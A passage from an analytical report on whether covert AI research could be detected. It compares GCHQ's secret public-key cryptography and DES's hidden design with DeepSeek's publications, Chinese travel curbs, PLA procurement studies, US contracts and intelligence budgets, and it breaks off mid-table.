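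Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He later found a simpler one that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. He was slow to write it up, partly because he had begun to doubt the theory. He admitted in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) that he had no proof that his earlier method was secure.

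By then academics had almost caught up. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea of what became known as public-key cryptography at an American computer conference. In November they published the same key-exchange method that Williamson had devised. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in April 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

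GCHQ said nothing about its own work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. It then began to release six internal papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, because Cocks was due to give a public talk on a related idea and the agency wanted to avoid speculation about his past.

### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It chose a design from IBM and took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. In 1977 it adopted the design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The bureau published the complete cipher but not the reasons for its design.

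DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits over sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The cipher would be easy to break without the S-boxes, so the choice of their entries is critical.

An attacker knows the tables but not the key, which the cipher mixes into the message before every lookup. Differential cryptanalysis works around this by comparing two messages. The mixing operation writes 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, the messages 1011 and 0010 differ in the pattern 1001. Mixing each with the key 0110 gives 1101 and 0100, which also differ in 1001. Any other key would leave the difference unchanged too, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

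The S-boxes then change the difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. For the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100, and eight of them produce the output difference 0010. An even spread over the sixteen possible output differences would give two. The attacker works out in advance which differences are most likely from round to round, then has a great many pairs of chosen messages enciphered by a machine that holds the secret key. When a pair comes out with the predicted final difference, the attacker can start to deduce bits of the key.

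A long chain of likely steps is still very unlikely as a whole. The most promising pattern for DES survives two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234, and the attack needs it to survive twelve:

(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who developed the attack in unclassified research, also estimated that it would take roughly that many chosen messages. Less carefully chosen tables would have made the attack much easier.

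Biham and Shamir began work on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and first published the method in 1990. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, a member of IBM's original DES team, disclosed that the team had known the method by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret because it worked against many ciphers and publication would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. Coppersmith does not say whether the NSA had found it first.

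### Working back from the cipher to the method

Outsiders noticed something odd about DES as early as 1976, when a group at Stanford University, including Diffie and Hellman, studied its S-boxes and recovered several of IBM's design rules. The National Bureau of Standards held a workshop at which 42 people from government, industry and universities examined the mathematics. They judged the cipher sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully while IBM withheld part of its reasoning.

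IBM answered that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it in public. The exchange appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). A careful reader of that document could have concluded that the NSA and IBM knew something about ciphers that academics did not.

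Many people suspected that the Data Encryption Standard contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Outside readers could not have told whether its unusual tables hid a weakness or a defence, because designers hiding either one would choose unusual tables and refuse to explain them. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but its full study was classified.

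The suspicion was also reasonable because the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made it easier to try every possibility. According to an internal NSA history quoted by the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64 and settled for 56. At an earlier workshop, one scientist had argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day. The same history records that the NSA helped strengthen the S-boxes, the tables that critics had wrongly suspected.

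Outside researchers studied DES for twelve years without explaining the design of its S-boxes. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1988) ruled out certain gross algebraic weaknesses in DES, which was reassuring but did not show what the designers had known. Once academics had discovered differential cryptanalysis, they could test the S-boxes and see that they resisted the attack far better than random tables would. This strongly suggested that IBM had known of the attack, which Coppersmith confirmed four years later. Outsiders could recognise the hidden method in the finished product only after discovering it themselves.

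The cipher also held clues to what its designers had missed. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that needs less text than differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith recalled that one of IBM's rules happened to help against it, but that the criteria did not include a stricter rule that would have helped more.

### What each indicator would have shown

An outsider would have learned very little from hiring. GCHQ was one of the few employers that recruited people for something close to pure mathematics, but signals agencies are large and always need mathematicians. The NSA (2012) put its own workforce at about 7,600 in 1952 and more than 30,000 in 2012. Three people did the core British work on public-key cryptography, and GCHQ had not recruited Cocks for that purpose, so his arrival would not have revealed the work.

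The discovery cost little more than a few salaries, so no one could have spotted it from a budget. Using Cocks's method would have cost GCHQ much more. The computers of the time would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow, so the agency decided against it. GCHQ shared the idea with allied agencies.

Publications offered no clue to the British work. Ellis explains that cryptography's value depends on secrecy, so professionals work in closed communities, and making a great discovery did not change how much a GCHQ mathematician published. IBM, by contrast, let the government publish the cipher, but without the reasons for it. That omission and the company's explanation were the best public clue in either case.

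Another apparent clue was misleading. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that some of its members' cryptography papers might break export rules. The press reported that he worked for the NSA and suggested that the agency was trying to suppress academic research. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative.

GCHQ built no products that used the new methods, so there were none to examine. DES was available to everyone, but until about 1990 academics did not know what to test it for.

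Gossip revealed more than any of these signs. Academics who worked with Cocks asked him awkward questions for years before 1997. Blaze, an American cryptographer, mentioned in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) that he had heard intelligence people use the British name for the idea, "non-secret encryption". By 1982 Diffie had heard enough to visit Ellis in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, and ask him in a pub how he had come to invent it. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, quotes Ellis's classified memo about the meeting, which claims he gave away practically nothing. But The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, citing the journalist Steven Levy, reports that Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did", which is close to a confession. In any case, the method had already been public for six years when they met.

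An outsider in the 1970s could therefore be nearly certain that GCHQ and the NSA employed cryptographers but have no idea what they had discovered. The agencies also did not know everything that academics knew. GCHQ had not anticipated one early family of public-key schemes, and Schneier says in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not think of digital signatures, which are now among the main uses of public-key cryptography.

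Even experts with inside knowledge can misjudge how close another team is to success. After Diffie and Hellman presented their idea in June 1976, Ellis wrote in a secret paper that they had little notion of how to make it work. According to Bomgardner, they had a working method a month later. Ellis had known for more than two years that the idea could work, and the team he was judging published its research. Someone assessing a secret team from its recruitment would have far less information.

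### How far the comparison with AI holds

The secrets lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Method | Known in secret | Published by academics | Secret knowledge confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 1997 |
| Encryption with two secret primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 1997 |
| Key exchange over an open line | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | 1997 |
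| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | 1994 |

Cocks could check on paper that his method recovered the message, but many frontier AI ideas have to be tested in large experiments on chips that are hard to hide. Secret AI research would be more like his work when researchers can test their ideas with little computing power.

AI researchers also differ from GCHQ's cryptographers. Ellis joined GCHQ in 1952 and was still there thirty years later, and Cocks rose to be its chief mathematician. Cocks says staff shared half-finished ideas with one another and gave up public credit, and that academics have to learn to do both when they join. AI researchers often move between employers and take what they know with them. A government that turned part of an AI company into a covert project would have to impose secrecy on people used to changing jobs, and any who left could reveal the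 project.

IBM's record is a reason not to rely too much on this. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, and there were also several consultants. Although they worked for a commercial company, differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years. But they had only one narrow secret to keep, and a large AI programme would have many more secrets and people.

Today's AI field is also crowded, so another laboratory might soon find the same method and publish it. Under a ban, however, nobody could lawfully rediscover and publish a forbidden training method, as Biham and Shamir did with differential cryptanalysis, and inspectors who found a suspiciously good model might not recognise how its makers had trained it. A verification body could employ its own experts to study forbidden methods, but it would then hold knowledge that the ban was meant to suppress.

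The dates in the table may also make such secrets look shorter-lived than they are. According to Ellis, agencies normally disclose a discovery only once secrecy has no further benefit, and in these cases academics had already published the methods. A method that nobody outside the agencies has rediscovered may still be secret, and therefore missing from the table.

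## DeepSeek's staff, papers and released models

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors in January 2025 even though it had already published most of its methods. On 20 January it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, about $600 billion, in a day. Investors had assumed that models this good needed far more hardware than DeepSeek appeared to have used.

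Unlike GCHQ's cryptographers, who worked in secret, DeepSeek published papers, named its staff and let anyone download its models. This openness makes its history an easy test of the usual indicators.

### The public record before R1

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export rules stopped their sale to China in 2022, and he founded DeepSeek the following year. In May 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that High-Flyer was one of a handful of companies in China with that many advanced chips. Anyone who had noticed the purchase earlier would probably have assumed that the fund wanted the chips for trading.

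DeepSeek trained its later models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the export rules. Outsiders disagreed about how many chips the company had, partly because of allegations of smuggling. Purchase records would not show rented chips either. Many Chinese companies turned to data centres in South-East Asia after Washington tightened its rules in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

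DeepSeek hired mostly current students and recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, as Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* describes. Liang said in a 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind the company's V2 model had returned from overseas. Such recruits are hard for outsiders to notice because they leave no senior post and many have published little.

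DeepSeek's papers are the best part of the record. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reprints the abstracts of five of them, and much of this timeline comes from those abstracts.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | First open-weight models, for code and general text |
| January 2024 | Paper on a model with 67 billion parameters, which DeepSeek rated above GPT-3.5 |
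| May 2024 | V2, with a paper on two cost-saving methods |
| June 2024 | A coding model that DeepSeek rated level with GPT-4 Turbo |
| August 2024 | Paper on the cluster of 10,000 A100 chips |
| November 2024 | Preview of R1 |
| December 2024 | V3, with its size and training hours |
| January 2025 | R1, with its training method |

An attentive reader could have seen DeepSeek move from GPT-3.5's level to roughly that of the best American models in about a year. Its Chinese competitors noticed early. V2 was so cheap that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices within weeks. Some specialists abroad noticed too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the company's models in his newsletter during 2024, and an English translation of Liang's interview was available by late November.

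Most investors paid no attention to V3's training hours, which had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. By then DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, which anybody could understand, whereas reading the papers took expertise and a reason to care about a hedge fund's side project.

### What the papers and models revealed

In the V2 paper, DeepSeek explained how it had cut its costs. One method, mixture-of-experts, divides parts of a model into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V2 had 236 billion parameters but used only 21 billion for each token.

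The other method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a chatbot writes, it stores information about every earlier token in the conversation, so its memory use grows with the text. DeepSeek compressed this information into much shorter lists of numbers. It reported that V2 needed 93.3% less of this memory than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model and cost 42.5% less to train.

V3 used both methods on a larger scale, and DeepSeek reported that its full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, which took about 11 times as many hours (30.84 million) on more powerful chips.

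Outsiders could check whether V3's figure was plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The reported chip-hours come to about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have had to perform roughly 330 trillion calculations a second. That is about a third of the H800's rated maximum at 16-bit precision, a realistic rate for a large training run. The comparison with Llama is also plausible, because Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 used, and was trained on a similar amount of text.

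This check could have exposed an impossible claim, though it could not prove that DeepSeek had reported its hours honestly. It would also help evaluators spot a model that performs better than its known inputs can explain. Because V3 is open-weight, they can also count its parameters and test it without relying on the company's own scores, though the files do not record how long training took.

The papers also named DeepSeek's staff, information that a foreign intelligence service would ordinarily work hard to get. V2's paper listed 105 people under research and engineering alone, and V3's listed 148 seven months later, about 40% more. R1's paper identified 18 core contributors among its 194 names and marked those who had left the team.

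However, the author lists are not reliable records of DeepSeek's staff. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, while The Decoder put the company's workforce at about 130 in early 2025. Some authors worked in business, compliance or data annotation (labelling examples for a model to learn from). Others may have been interns or former employees.

### What the published work left out

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" priced the model's chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people took this figure, DeepSeek's best known, for the cost of developing the model. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. If that is right, the published figure covered about 1% of the total and was nearly useless as a guide to the size of the programme.

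Companies seldom publish their failures. R1's paper described two approaches that had not worked, but a project of this size must have had many more. The supplement to the version that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives the number of mathematics and coding problems used in training but does not explain where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected them, according to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a critical essay on the publisher's community site.

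Outsiders also could not see models that DeepSeek chose not to release. It might have had a stronger model, or a team whose work never appeared in a paper. A company like this could easily conduct forbidden research among its unreported experiments, and its openness about its other work would make it look less suspicious.

### Tracing careers from author lists

Zegart and Johnston, at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, used the author lists to find out where DeepSeek's people had trained. In February 2025, they searched OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications, for 223 names from the five papers. They found profiles for 211 and known affiliations for 201. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

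| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had them for a single year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or more. The most common path, which 19 of them followed, was to start in China, go abroad and then return to China.

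The study's arithmetic is mostly correct. The chart of how many papers each person wrote adds up to 222 authors, while the text gives 223. The lower figure also fits better with the 11 people whom Zegart and Johnston could not find. They wrongly describe the five papers as all of the company's openly available research. DeepSeek had also published papers on its mixture-of-experts design and on mathematical reasoning, among others.

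More seriously, some of the careers probably belong to other people. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested the database on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that it had trouble separating people with identical names, and that it split the careers of 87 of the Chinese scholars across more than one author record.

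The list of American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's study appears to contain such errors. It includes Pfizer, a cancer centre and a children's hospital. It also includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Both names appear in the small print of many papers, and neither organisation is likely to have employed a DeepSeek engineer.

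Some individual careers in the study also look wrong. It describes Liang, the founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but he studied at Zhejiang University and the usual accounts of his life mention no American career. It lists more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York for Minghua Zhang, but a professor of that name there studies the atmosphere. It places Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, at Microsoft's British laboratory, but papers from his student years mention an internship at the company's Beijing laboratory.

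Confusing people who share a name makes a team look more international than it is, so the true share with American experience was probably below 24%. Splitting one person's record has the opposite effect because it hides real stays abroad, but none of the odd entries suggests that this error was larger. The main finding, that most of DeepSeek's authors had trained in China, is therefore probably right. College Towns, a newsletter about universities, looked up biographies by hand and found that Peking University dominated the team's education. Checking by hand is slow but safer when an accusation may depend on one person's career.

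More than half of this team had no recorded affiliation outside China, and those who had been abroad came back over many years, often after short stays. An agency that tracked only international moves, using visa records and lists of returning scientists, would have missed most of the team and would not have seen a laboratory forming in Hangzhou.

Moves into China by foreigners are rarer. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey. A group of foreign specialists arriving at one Chinese institute would therefore stand out, though China's new visa for scientists and generous grants would be an innocent explanation. Third countries also matter. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying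 to leave the country* cites a study by the think tank Carnegie China, which tracked 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and found that Singapore was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do postgraduate study.

Tracing careers may also be getting harder. The first study lacked affiliations for 22 of the 223 authors it covered, or 10%, while the update lacked them for 85 of 356, or 24%. The update used a stricter rule for including authors, which may explain part of the increase. But a company that hires people straight from university will always have many staff with no record to trace.

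### Limits on travel

In March 2025, two months after R1's release, The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially researchers. According to NDTV's account of the report, the concerns were leaks and departures. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had imposed the travel restrictions, or how many people they covered.

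In May 2026, Chinese government agencies began requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that officials chose people for their relevance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone. From July, new investment rules also limited companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

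On 15 September China introduced exit bans for people it considered a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. Later that month Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed Beijing's approval even for short trips.

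The 2025 travel limits could have been meant to protect trade secrets. DeepSeek had suddenly become famous, its researchers knew things that competitors would pay for, and its parent company held their passports. Trade secrecy explains the later rules poorly, because they require executives' children to ask the government for permission to travel, and no company can impose that requirement.

Fear of detention fits the official advice of early 2025 to avoid the United States, but it explains why people need approval to travel anywhere abroad only if officials also worried about arrests in countries friendly to Washington. Fear of losing people and technology to foreign companies fits that requirement better. Business Standard reported that officials grew more concerned after Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and temporarily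 barred the founders from leaving China.

State control is therefore the best explanation for the 2026 rules, although the state probably had the commercial motives too. Even the people affected may not know who ordered a restriction. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* notes that employers sometimes presented handing over passports as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

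None of this is much evidence of a covert project. Beijing has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms, and it now treats some commercial AI staff the same way. The rules also weaken other indicators, because they give specialists an innocent reason to miss foreign conferences and fewer chances to talk to outsiders.

The names of the people whose travel is restricted would be more useful. If one of them had no important public work, an analyst would have reason to ask what that person worked on. The government does not publish the names, but the reports above relied on people familiar with the rules, so some information leaks.

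### If an open company stopped publishing

DeepSeek was still publishing in April 2026, when it released V4 with a paper. It is uncertain whether China will let its companies keep doing so. In July, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined three outcomes if the Chinese company Z.ai developed an equivalent of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Z.ai might release the model openly, the government might at first restrict it to ministries and trusted companies, or the state might keep the full version secret for its own use.

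Three of ChinaTalk's writers considered secrecy the least likely outcome, at 10%, 15% and 20%. A fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45%, partly because of China's long history of secret strategic projects. If the model were not released openly, that would rule out the first outcome and raise the three lower estimates to about 18%, 19% and 31%. Those three writers' odds would still make restricted release more likely than secrecy.

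A laboratory may also stop releasing models for commercial or legal reasons. ChinaTalk notes that some Chinese developers have begun to keep models closed to make money, and cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. Hindustan Times reports that China has since passed laws banning the export of frontier models and source code. It is unclear how such laws would apply to a model that anyone can download. If every Chinese laboratory stopped releasing models in the same month, a new rule would be the obvious explanation.

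A halt at one company would be more informative, especially if its competitors continued and its researchers disappeared from view without changing jobs. Zhang thinks that staff would be harder to hide than computing power, because China has few star researchers and they know one another. She therefore expects that the state would absorb part of an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory.

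Outsiders could start by checking the author lists on DeepSeek's papers. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers covered in the Hoover Institution's update. If most of them were missing from the next paper while the rest of the company carried on as before, it would be reasonable to ask where they had gone.

But DeepSeek could easily avoid raising that question by leaving their names on the list. Similarly, in the secret outcome ChinaTalk describes, Z.ai keeps releasing consumer models and open research while a separate, vetted team works for the state. Outsiders could still read papers and test models, but none would come from the secret team.

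## Government budgets, tenders and job notices in China and the United States

A team working secretly for the state inside a company such as Z.ai might publish nothing, but it would still need funding. Governments record their spending in budgets, grants, tenders and contract awards. They publish much of this material, partly to attract competing bids and discourage corruption, and even armed forces publish some of theirs. Foreign analysts have used these records to work out what the Chinese military buys under the label of AI.

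### How CSET read the Chinese military's purchases

The most detailed public studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For the first, *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 procurement records that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were labelled "confidential" or "secret", and outsiders could read little more than their titles.

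The study focused on 18,354 public contract awards, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the titles for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They read the matches and excluded 180, such as those in which "learning" referred to military education. That left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9% of the awards.

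The researchers sorted these contracts by purpose. The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. To check the sorting, the researchers had an AI assistant called Elicit label the same contracts. Its labels matched theirs in only half of cases at first, and in 62% after one researcher reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. The number of contracts is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by purpose.

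The study's best-known figure is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but only 205 of the 343 contracts had a listed price, and those totalled about $49 million over eight months. Fedasiuk and colleagues reached the larger figure by applying AI's 1.9% share of contracts to the PLA's entire equipment budget, which they estimate at about $86 billion. This assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts, and that its share is the same in secret purchases as in public ones. They consider the result a minimum, because the biggest AI projects are probably classified and much of the spending is on research instead of equipment. But it could also be too high, since a typical AI contract in the records was worth only $240,000, while a single warship costs hundreds of millions.

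In the second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They classified each notice twice, once by keywords in its title and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and a person decided where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included hardware that might contain AI and any collection, processing or labelling of data. The title keywords included "data", "server" and "experiment".

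The notices listed 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 had won at least two contracts. CSET looked up these 338 and sorted them into three groups.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total of published prices |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with no declared state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million |
| State-owned companies, including their institutes | not stated in the text | $242.9 million |

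State-owned companies still received most of the money, but the PLA also bought from many young private firms. CSET classified companies by the ownership they disclosed, which probably understates the state's role. The private company with the most contracts was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It counted as private because it reported no state owner, although CSET acknowledges that iFlytek has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

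McFaul and colleagues' conclusion that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases during the two years is stronger than their data allow. They lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, and they warn elsewhere in the study that they cannot draw firm conclusions about the trend. If only May to December of each year is compared, which avoids the gap, the number of notices rises from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, though the study gives it as 16%. The PLA might have bought more AI, or it might only have published more of what it bought.

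CSET acknowledges other limits in the study. It contains no classified documents, about a quarter of the notices give no price, and CSET does not claim that the sample represents all of the PLA's purchases. Award notices also contain little detail about the technology itself. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) therefore uses thousands of requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants before it chooses a supplier. CSET reports evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips and using large language models trained on American hardware. Using these models does not show that the PLA is researching how to train better ones.

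### One contract, from notice to conclusion

In November 2023, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The contract's title is one of the closest to algorithmic research among the awards that McFaul and colleagues describe.

The supplier, approximate sum and date are well established. The university is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which have close ties to the military, and it won 33 of the contracts in the collection, more than any of the other six. Notices of this kind usually include the buyer's name. The buyer's name does not appear in the study, but most of the study's notices came from the PLA and the rest from defence companies, so the buyer was almost certainly military.

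It is much less clear what the university sold. Chinese military buyers often write "a certain" to withhold a name, and another title in the collection has "XX" in place of a word. CSET gives this contract's title only in English, where "model" could mean a mathematical model or a model of aircraft. If it means an aircraft, the algorithm might steer a drone or clean up its radar signals.

The university's other work makes something of that kind likely. It has a national research centre for unmanned aircraft, and Fedasiuk and colleagues had already named it as one of the main developers of intelligent flight control. "Design and verification" also sounds like an order for a working component, because open-ended research rarely includes a promise to verify the result.

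The price is more than four times the average for research institutions in the study, but it doesn't show whether the work is on AI training or flight software. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its own chip time, the money would rent an advanced chip for 350,000 hours, or about an eighth of the time DeepSeek reported for training V3. That is plenty for small experiments on training methods. The same sum would also pay a few engineers to write and test flight software for a couple of years.

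An analyst could therefore report confidently that a defence university sold an algorithm to a military customer, and that the algorithm probably concerned unmanned vehicles. Nothing in the notice suggests frontier AI. To find out whether the work involved it, the analyst would need the technical requirements attached to the tender, a paper by the team, or a conversation with someone who did the work.

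Some titles may make a purchase sound more sinister than it was. In November 2020 the PLA's Information Engineering University bought an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" from an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite this as an example of the Chinese military exploring AI for disinformation. However, the related products the wholesaler advertised were devices, priced between $6,000 and $56,000, that record which websites people visit and link the visits to real names. The university could have wanted one to monitor its own students. It might also have ordered something the wholesaler did not advertise, so a disinformation purpose remains possible.

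Other titles make the purpose clear. Chin, in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won one contract for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons, and others for tracking fast targets and designing underwater drones. These are plainly military AI, but they might all be legal under a ban on frontier research, so the notices that are easiest to understand may be the least useful to a verification body.

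### The United States through foreign eyes

A Chinese analyst studying the United States in the same way would have far more to read. The Pentagon publishes thousands of pages each year describing its research programmes and listing their past and planned spending, though some entries contain only the words "Classified Programs" and a sum.

Analysts would struggle to say how much the American military spends on AI, because the money is spread across programmes for aircraft, logistics and much else. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite analyses that put the Pentagon's 2020 spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. In *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023), Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues used both countries' procurement records from the same eight months of 2020, but compared them only where they thought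 it appropriate.

American contract notices can mislead too. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start, and OpenAI described the work as applying its models to tasks such as administration, health care for service members and cyber defence. On that description, the contract was mostly for using frontier models, which OpenAI had developed outside the contract at its own expense. A keyword search for "frontier AI" would still rank the notice at the top of the list.

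The Genesis Mission would probably worry a foreign observer more. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on it, and use them to speed up work in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department also designs and maintains American nuclear warheads. In December it announced more than $320 million in initial investments and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

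Genesis is presented as a programme to apply AI to science. It is public, has a published timetable, and Congress can ask about its budget, which one would not expect of a covert project. But under a ban it would make good civilian cover, because it brings together government scientists, very large computers, staff with security clearances and the companies that know most about frontier training. The published budget would look much the same if a few dozen of these people worked on forbidden training methods.

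A foreign analyst would also find Americans openly calling for a secret programme. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how to run such a project, and published the result with some passages blacked out. This campaign is better evidence against the existence of a national project in early 2025 than for it, though it may show only that well-connected advocates had not heard of one. People seldom campaign for a project they know exists, and Harris and Harris complain that the government lacks a clear view of what the leading laboratories can do. They quote a former researcher who said officials were "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs".

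### Job notices

Many American employers state in job notices that the work requires a security clearance, the government's permission to handle secrets. Some name the level, and the nuclear weapons laboratories may ask for a "Q" clearance, which the Department of Energy grants. Machine-learning jobs with such requirements are easy to search for, and a search would turn up a great many.

Most AI job notices that require a security clearance have an ordinary explanation. Roughly four million Americans hold a clearance, and AI companies need cleared staff to install and maintain their products on classified networks. Anthropic, for instance, announced versions of Claude for national security customers in June 2025. A single notice is therefore almost no evidence of secret research. It would be more notable if an employer wanted cleared people to work on training large models but had no product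 to sell to the government.

Chinese notices are harder to read in this way because state institutions routinely ask recruits to pass a political check, even for ordinary jobs. The requirement therefore does little to distinguish secret work from other work. Analysts have had more success using job notices to map an industry. McFaul and colleagues cite earlier CSET research that used them to identify Jiangsu and Guangdong as leading centres of AI research and development. Either country can staff a covert project without advertising, by approaching people privately or transferring staff who already have the right permissions.

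### Intelligence spending and what each country exposes

American intelligence agencies are the most obvious place to hide a research programme. By law, the government must publish the total that Congress gives to the national intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion for 2024. It also publishes a separate total for military intelligence, which was $29.8 billion for the same year. It does not publish how much each agency received or what the money was for, on the grounds that this could harm national security.

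Outsiders saw more in August 2013, when The Washington Post published parts of that year's secret US intelligence budget, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents divided the $52.6 billion total by agency and purpose. They mentioned an investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", meaning new ways to break codes, but the published pages did not explain what these were. A reader could tell that the agencies were funding secret mathematics, which is about as much as an outsider could have said of GCHQ in 1973.

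China publishes no equivalent total for its intelligence services. The two countries' records compare as follows.

| Record | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
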